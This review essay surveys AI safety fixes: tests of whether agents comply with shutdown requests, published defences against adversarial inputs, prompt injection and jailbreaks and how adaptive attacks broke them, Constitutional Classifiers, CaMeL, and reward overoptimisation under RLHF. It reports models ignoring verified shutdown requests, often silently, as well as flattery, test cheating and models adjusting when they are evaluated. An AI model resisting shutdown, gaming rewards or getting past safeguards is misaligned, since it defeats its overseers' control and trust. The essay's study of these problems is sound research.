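Thorstad doubts that shutdown is as hard as the formal work suggests. Staying on helps with many goals, but an agent may also care about what people want, and a catastrophe would hurt many of its other goals. A request to shut down also gives the agent new information. Thorstad's dog, for example, prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and an agent that cares about people may prefer something else afterwards.

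Thorstad's point about the theorem is fair, but it relies on much the same reasoning as the off-switch game. Carey's robot also received the request, but ignored it because of a sign error. Thorstad's argument does show that advocates of the formal work need evidence that real agents are likely to have faults like that one. The test by Schlatter and colleagues provides only a little, because it used a single task with no serious harm at stake, and most of the resistance that remained after the first instruction came from one model.

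Thorstad also objects that the formal designs carry a high safety tax, and argues this in detail for Thornley's agents. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a perfectly neutral one presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness would still give the neutral agent the highest score, because it collects as many coins as possible for each run length.

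A defender of the design could reply that this loss is intended, because the agent loses coins only when it can affect how long it runs, and the designers don't want it to care about that. Thorstad acknowledges that Cullen and colleagues know their measure leaves out the extra coins. The objection also doesn't apply to every design, since Hudson's agent loses nothing before a request. Still, many ways of extending a run are harmless, and few people would buy a robot that decides at random whether to recharge its battery. Whether the loss is acceptable depends a lot on how well plain instructions work.

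In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested more widely whether models comply with shutdown requests. They inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of agents working on software tasks and observed how a model responded. In the main experiment, the model could check whether the request carried a trusted operator's cryptographic signature. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, with six requests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% on real developers' sessions.

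They also ran a smaller experiment without the signature check, and another in which they hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results that the model would read. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the most resistance.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
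| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that can't check who is asking it to stop may obey a saboteur or ignore its real operator. The signature check seems to help a great deal, and it is ordinary security engineering that needs no theory of the agent's goals. However, the version with the check also named a trusted operator and reminded the model that it could verify the request, so those changes may explain some of the improvement.

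Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request, and these cases made up 60.8% of the failures on the developers' sessions. A common explanation was that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi was told that the token budget was almost gone and ordered to stop, it chose to hurry up and apply its fix. Without the signature check, 77% of the failures were silent. The model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator watching only for open refusals would have missed them.

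These tests begin when the shutdown request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making one would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues note. The formal designs try to remove the incentive for such manipulation, and low refusal rates are very little evidence of whether a model has that incentive.

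## How many published defences against adversarial inputs survived testing?

The fake shutdown requests that Biyani and colleagues hid in files were a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get help that developers trained the model to refuse. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered in a way that people barely notice but that causes a model to misread it.

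Researchers have published many defences against all three, and other researchers have attacked those defences in batches. In four such studies between 2017 and 2025, they attacked 44 defences and broke or seriously weakened 42.

| Year | Defences | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | Proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples | All evaded |
| 2018 | 9 | Every paper at one conference that met certain conditions | 6 broken, 1 partly broken, 2 held |
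| 2020 | 13 | Papers from three leading conferences, one for each idea | All broken |
| 2025 | 12 | Language-model defences of four different kinds | All broken, most with attack success above 90% |

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner wrote the 2017 study. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the start of a cycle in which researchers propose defences and others soon break them.

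*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) comes closest to giving a real failure rate. It examined nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. It excluded two defences that came with proofs and one that claimed to work only against attackers without access. Seven of the nine failed at least partly, though the sample covers only one conference in one year.

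Florian Tramèr and colleagues chose papers that each illustrated a different idea for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, and reported on every defence they chose. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also aimed for variety in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), so neither sample can give a failure rate for the field.

### Why the original tests misled

Someone who has a copy of an image classifier can calculate its gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel to make a wrong answer more likely. Most attacks on images take many small steps in that direction. Seven of the nine defences from 2018 made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no proper gradient. The standard attacks then failed, so the defences looked strong. But altered images that could fool the classifier still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by estimating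 the gradient in other ways.

They also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. One is that an attack fails even when there is no limit on how much it can change an image. Such an attack could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so it should succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure when limited to smaller changes is little evidence that the defence works.

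Researchers learned from this and began testing more defences against adaptive attacks. Hardly any defences had faced one in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, using only known tools and attacks simpler than those in the original papers. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had searched for inputs that scored highly on a measure that was a poor guide to whether the attack had worked, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed to find a successful attack.

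When researchers turned to language models, testing got worse again. Many tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks and injections, which have the same weakness as lists of banned plans. Nasr and colleagues instead used methods that improve an attack based on its results, and ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | How it works | What adaptive attacks achieved |
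|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Marks or repeats the trusted instructions, or adds a protective prompt | At least 95% success |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teaches the model to resist a collection of attacks | 96% to 100% success |
| Filters (4) | A separate model looks for malicious text | Over 90% success against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | Runs a secret test to see whether the text has changed the model's behaviour | One bypassed every time, the other 95% of the time by an attacker who knew the design |

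The defences did far worse against adaptive attacks than against standard ones. The defence MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks from a standard list but 96% of adaptive ones. Two of the prompting defences let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and in some cases let them see how suspicious a filter found each attempt. Most real attackers have fewer resources and less information. The results show that the near-zero attack success rates in most of the original papers understated what a determined attacker could do, but not that the twelve defences are worthless. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters still help stop unsophisticated attacks. People were also still better than programs at finding attacks. On a subset of the tests, the human participants collectively succeeded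 every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence to survive the 2018 study was adversarial training, in the version developed by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues. At each step of training, a program looks for the small change to each image that most confuses the network as it currently stands. The network then learns to classify the altered image correctly. Formally, training looks for the network settings θ that minimise the average of

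max L(x + δ, y; θ),

where L is the network's error on image x with correct label y, and the maximum is over all changes δ that alter no colour value by more than a set amount.

Athalye and colleagues attacked a network trained this way on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, changing pixels by up to about 8 of 256 brightness levels. The network still classified 47% of the images correctly, while several of the broken defences got none right. Another defence that held, a variant of the same method that needs less computation, got 15% right against smaller changes.

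At 47% accuracy, the defence fails against more than half of attacks, so most people would not call it secure. It counts as a survivor because its developers made a modest claim that the attacks did not disprove. Zhang and colleagues report that it still held up in tests as of 2026, but with substantial drawbacks, since it makes a network less accurate on ordinary images and works poorly for large models. It also protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, so a network trained to withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone makes a large change to a few of them.

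Like adversarial training, three of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues broke trained a model on attacks, but they relied on collections of fairly weak ones. Adversarial training generates new attacks against the current network at every step, so the network can't succeed by memorising old ones.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing comes with a guarantee, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out in 2019. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

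Suppose the noise on each colour value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies of an image x. An attacker alters the image by δ, whose length r is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. How far can the share of "cat" answers fall?

The noisy copies of x form a cloud around x, and the noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud a distance r away. The classifier labels every image in some region "cat". We know only that this region contains a share p of the cloud around x, so we have to assume that it contains as little as possible of the other cloud. The worst-case region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because the points there are the most common in the cloud around x relative to the other cloud.

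For the region to contain a share p of the cloud around x, the boundary has to be a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this. The altered image is r closer to the boundary, so the share of "cat" answers around it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

"Cat" still wins as long as this is more than a half, which is true whenever r is less than

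R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

R is called the certified radius. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If p is 0.6, R falls to about 0.13. No attack within this radius can change the answer, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. However, the developers have to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. The classifier also has to run many times for each image.

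If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1.16 is slightly more than changing one value from its minimum to its maximum. An attacker would usually spread the change over the whole image. A small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and a length of 1.16 lets the attacker change each of them by about 5 brightness levels out of 255. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so the same length allows a change of less than one level each.

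Changing every value in the larger photograph by 8 levels is often hard to see, but the change has a length of about 12. Certifying a change that long with p at 0.99 would require a σ of about 5.2. That noise is several times larger than the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise a cat through it. This is why Zhang and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that certified radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see. The proof is correct, but it covers too small a range of changes to stop a realistic attack.

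Zhang and colleagues also showed that current products are still vulnerable. They used basic techniques about ten years old to alter eight photographs of well-documented historical events, with changes of up to 8 levels, and asked models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview every time.

### Constitutional Classifiers

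Anthropic took a different approach to jailbreaks by putting filters around its models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what a model may and may not discuss. It might allow questions about household chemicals and forbid questions about how to get restricted ones. The researchers used language models to write many examples of each kind, had these translated, reworded and disguised in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

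The aim was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. Someone with little training would need reliable answers to many questions to make a chemical weapon, so one lucky answer would not help much.

Sharma and colleagues first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a protected prototype model to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and nobody succeeded. One apparent success resulted from a software error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

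Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts worked 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing power required by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000.

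A defence with a low average attack success rate can still fail, because an attacker can keep trying and then reuse whatever works. If each attempt had a 4.4% chance of success and attempts were independent, 16 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a protected model for a week. The protections held for five days, but on the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak.

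The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. A program immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally have responded to what it saw. Participants still broke this version, by the standard Sharma and colleagues had set.

### What the 2026 version changed

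Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, traced many of the remaining failures to the use of separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. An attacker could disguise a harmful exchange so that neither half looked harmful by itself. Rather than train the classifiers on each new disguise, the researchers switched to a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which removes the blind spot the disguises shared.

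This classifier took 50% more computation to run than the older pair, so Anthropic added a first stage that checks every conversation with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations. The probe needs very little extra computation because the model has already computed those activations. In a one-month trial, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. It blocked 0.05% of ordinary traffic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

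Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
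| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

People in the programme attacked the last version for 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. But the vulnerability counts are too small for this row alone to show that it is more secure. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 vulnerabilities, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half that rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps.

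Stronger attackers have done better. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports an automated search that produced universal jailbreaks of both Constitutional Classifiers and the input filter for OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), attacks made with this method got past Anthropic's deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of a set of biology prompts.

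UK AISI points out that the method took months to develop, and that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers. The method also made hundreds of thousands of requests, a pattern that a classifier can't detect by looking at one conversation at a time. A company that monitors patterns across its traffic could detect it and ban the account long before the search finished. UK AISI recommends this kind of monitoring, and both companies have added protections against the method.

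Constitutional Classifiers are still a patch in the sense that they don't remove any information about weapons from the model they protect. They have made jailbreaks much harder, but some attackers have still got past them.

### How the leading developers compare

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison of companies' safeguards. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and generated 1,000 random combinations of them. An experienced tester put together another 500. The team tried the combinations on the companies' latest flagship models, using 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and dropped weak combinations early to save money. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five fields. *Introducing the AI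 Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

These are very large differences between companies with similar resources, and Timm and colleagues note that the defences the weaker models lack are publicly described and already used elsewhere. Grok 4.5's improvement over Grok 4.3 looks like a narrow patch. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older model and none on the newer one, but the newer model did no better in the other four fields.

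The zeros are harder to interpret because Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the model's responses, which would have cost too much to run at this scale, and tested only a sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations. Even if 1,000 random tries find nothing, up to about 0.3% of combinations could still work, which would be around 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The "over $14,000" figure is what an attacker would probably have to spend using FAR.AI's random search, and a better method could be cheaper. CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response* reports that Amazon researchers jailbroke Claude Fable 5 soon after its launch and that Anthropic then updated a classifier to block that exploit.

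The leaderboard is good at identifying weak safeguards, but a high ranking doesn't prove that a safeguard is strong. Timm and colleagues say much the same about meeting their minimum standard.

### Limiting what an injection can do

The filters described so far are meant to recognise bad text. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is built on the assumption that some bad text will get through, and it limits what that text can do. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but it can't use tools, so it can only fill in values that the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a set of rules before each action.

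Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email from a plumber. The program finds the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in the email to delete the user's files, the instruction has no effect because the program has no step that deletes files. The attacker could still change the account number, so a rule might require the user to approve any payment to an account number that came from an email.

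The protection doesn't rely on recognising the attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help. The rules must be right, and the software must have no serious bugs. Planted text can still make a summary false, since a summary is only a value. The protection also doesn't stop jailbreaks, because there the attacker is the user whose request the program follows.

CaMeL makes the agent less useful. Someone who asks an agent to "do whatever is on the list my manager sent" wants the contents of an email to decide what the agent does, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Users also have to approve more actions, and somebody has to write the rules. Anthropic's classifiers, by comparison, block about one ordinary exchange in 2,000. CaMeL therefore reduces usefulness more than a filter does, but an attacker can't get round it just by disguising an attack better. It was not among the twelve defences that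 Nasr and colleagues attacked.

### What predicted survival?

A defence's type of mechanism was a poor predictor of whether it survived testing. Nasr and colleagues easily got past four filters, and even combining several didn't stop them. Anthropic's filters, however, withstood thousands of hours of attacks before anyone found a universal jailbreak. Three language-model defences that relied on training on attacks failed, but such training worked, within limits, for image classifiers.

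Having a guarantee was the best predictor of whether a defence's claim would hold up. A correctly certified radius doesn't need retesting, because the proof already covers every attack within it. But attackers can go beyond the radius, and most realistic attacks on large images do. CaMeL's restrictions cover a more useful range of threats because they apply to what an agent can do rather than to how much an attacker has changed its input.

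Among defences without a guarantee, the quality of testing mattered most, but an adaptive test alone was not enough. Nearly all of the thirteen defences from 2020 had been through one. The defences that did better had faced new attacks throughout their development. Adversarial training generates new attacks at every training step, and Anthropic paid people to attack successive versions of its system and redesigned it around what they found. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that language models' resistance to jailbreaks follows investment in safeguards and has little to do with the model's capability (R² = 0.097).

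That also makes the comparison a little unfair. Anthropic could spend far more on its classifiers than most academic groups can spend on a defence. Some of the failed defences might have done better with the same money and several more rounds of repair.

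## Was training on human feedback a partial fix worth having?

The refusals that jailbreaks bypass usually come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts a model towards answers that people rate highly. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call RLHF a "default ingredient" in the training of language models. RLHF is probably the most widely used fix in AI safety that is known to be incomplete. Researchers who worked on it described its main gaps years before ChatGPT.

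### From comparisons to a trained model

People can often tell which of two answers is better, and RLHF turns those judgements into a reward in three steps.

First, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons. Next, they train a reward model, which is a neural network that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The usual assumption is that a person prefers y to another answer y′ with probability

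1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))),

so an answer that scores 2 points higher should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible. Finally, reinforcement learning, often with PPO, trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The reward model replaces the human raters at this stage because training needs far more ratings than people could give.

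The score can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what people would choose, or because people choose an answer that only looks good. In one early experiment, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### What researchers expected in 2018

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) hoped that learned rewards would provide a single method for dealing with side effects, resistance to shutdown and every other problem that comes from giving an agent the wrong objective. They argued that if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward produces it, such as one given only when everything the agent has done so far is acceptable. This is true, but as with the exact reward for the office robot, it leaves open how to get that reward.

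They also listed five obstacles: people might not be able to give enough feedback, the reward model might fail in unfamiliar situations, the agent might exploit the reward model's errors, some mistakes would be unacceptable even once, and an agent with the right reward might still learn the wrong behaviour. In principle, a better reward model would stop agents from exploiting its errors, but whether this would work in practice was an open question, and they called it "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

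Leike and colleagues already had an example from Atari games, in which researchers had trained a reward model, frozen it and used it to train a new agent. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score fell sharply. Leike and colleagues recommended continuing human feedback during training, so that people can correct the reward model's errors as the agent finds them. They also wrote that a method which stops working as agents improve "can only serve as a stopgap".

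### The KL penalty

Developers usually also penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. They look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the model before this stage of training and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

which is 0 if the two models behave identically and large if the new one often writes answers that the old one almost never wrote. The reward model learned from answers like the old model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones.

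Suppose a model gives an honest answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The trained model would flatter 23% of the time if β is 1, 45% if β is 0.5, and nearly always if β is 0.1.

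The KL penalty is a patch because it limits how much a model can exploit an error in the reward but doesn't correct the error. It also holds back real improvements.

### When a higher score means worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model optimises a learned reward too hard in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised against those.

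One way to optimise is to keep the best-scoring of n answers, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true score was close to

d · (α − β · d) for the best of n answers, and
d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model (this β is not the strength of the penalty). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

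To see how the two scores diverge, suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. These numbers are made up, but the real proxy scores also rose roughly linearly with d.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

Going from 150 answers to 22,000 raises the proxy score by half and lowers the true score by a quarter. A developer who looked only at the proxy would think the model was still improving.

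Gao and colleagues attribute most of this fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread, then half of any increase in the proxy is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls.

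The KL penalty did little in these experiments except stop training earlier. At a given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not change the true score. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

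Their formula also supports the advice from 2018 to keep collecting feedback. If developers divide the reinforcement learning into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts a gain in true score of β · d · log k. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

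### Rare answers with enormous scores

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a KL penalty can fail much worse. They wrote the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and asked how often the error is extremely large. An error X is heavy-tailed if extreme values are not very rare. Formally, this means that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t above 0.

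Suppose a new policy copies the starting model, except that it sometimes picks an answer with an error of at least x, just often enough to raise its average score by 5 or more. Its KL divergence from the starting model depends on how often the starting model gives such answers.

| Size of error, x | How often the policy uses it | KL if the chance of such an error was 1/x² | KL if the chance was e^−x |
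|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 200 | 0.04 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 200,000 | 0.00008 | 5 |

With the heavy tail (1/x²), the policy can get the same increase for almost no penalty by using a larger error less often. Its other answers haven't changed, so it is no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the error rather than the true value, that policy is hardly any better than the starting model.

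The result is much better with light tails such as e^−x. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed would also do better in this example, because it would be about 25 in both rows if applied to whole answers, but it could still fail with a heavier tail.

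Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text that one of the models overrated, and found that using the best of these in 1% of answers would raise the average score by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35. So this failure probably isn't a problem for reward models like these and, as with other hackable proxies, training may never reach the bad policy. But the good result for light tails assumes independent errors, which real errors probably aren't, so it doesn't guarantee that RLHF is safe.

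Capping the reward rules out the extreme failure, as it does for other rare exploits with huge rewards. A coding task that gives 1 point for passing its tests already has a cap, so it is safe from this failure, although models still cheat on such tasks. A reward for making a program run faster might not be safe, since an agent that tampered with the clock could record a millionfold speed-up.

### What more comparisons can buy

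The most useful recent addition concerns how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support, which Gao and colleagues had left open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

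Data sets a limit because comparisons only give information about the answers in them. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so a policy can do no better than to pick the best suitable one. The best of N draws from a normal distribution rises only with the square root of log N. If p is 1, raising the ceiling by about a third from its level at 1,000 comparisons takes 300,000 comparisons, and doubling it takes about 8 trillion.

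Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula fitted the results closely, with an R² between 97% and 99%. It implies that developers should let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a higher limit risks overoptimisation and a lower one wastes data. This gives the KL limit a better theoretical basis than it had in 2022. But the theory assumes normally distributed true rewards, and the experiments again used a reward model in place of people, so neither covers mistakes that human raters make.

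### Was it good for the field?

By 2023, safety researchers were arguing about whether they should have developed RLHF. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. Christiano wanted to get the simple version working so that people could study the harder problems. It would also provide parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate, where AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He never expected the simple version to be enough, because people can't always judge the consequences of what an AI does, and an AI might behave well until it was too late to correct it.

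The claim that RLHF made harder problems easier to study holds up fairly well. Gao and colleagues based their experiments on the set-up for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. But a reward model supplied the comparisons behind Gao and colleagues' curves, so researchers could have found overoptimisation without a commercial product. Much of the cheating by coding agents comes from training on automatic tests, and RLHF did little to reveal it.

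The main complaint was that RLHF made language models profitable sooner. One critic guessed that ChatGPT had attracted roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought ordinary supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was a free, convenient chatbot built on a model that people had underestimated.

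The best available comparison is between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting a real but modest improvement. This is weak evidence for either side, since the two models may have differed in other ways and the older one also learned from human ratings. The critic's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic called it economically unviable, but the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess.

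The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first seemed to. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. One respondent estimated that this increase might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two, and that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money would do more harm than that, because more of it would go directly into building human-level AI.

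Christiano also argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. A commenter objected that this would cancel the benefits as well as the harms. The reply was that developing it sooner still matters. That is true, but it applies equally to the harms.

Critics also said that RLHF hides faults, because it trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that only looks good. Christiano agreed that it could, but pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF. Without RLHF, developers would have used other quick fixes, and he doubted that visible, superficial problems would have pushed them to look for deep solutions.

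More recent observations make the worry about hidden faults more plausible. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that the part of a model that talks to users and apologises to them doesn't seem to control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to an ambassador who sincerely wants peace while the government at home plans an invasion. If that is right, people who reward a model for pleasant conversation may learn little about how it will act. But neither observation shows that RLHF is the cause. To find out, researchers would need a similar model that was made usable without training on human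 approval.

RLHF was probably worth having as a fix for everyday failures, such as ignoring instructions. It is harder to say whether it made the world safer, because that depends on how much of the commercial boom it caused and on what safety researchers would have done with a few extra weeks.

### RLHF in late 2026

Developers still use RLHF, but they now combine it with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests. They have also put more effort into explaining what they want. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, around five values and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind these principles, which might help in situations no rater has seen. Developers still need a way to tell whether a model follows the principles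 or just sounds as if it does.

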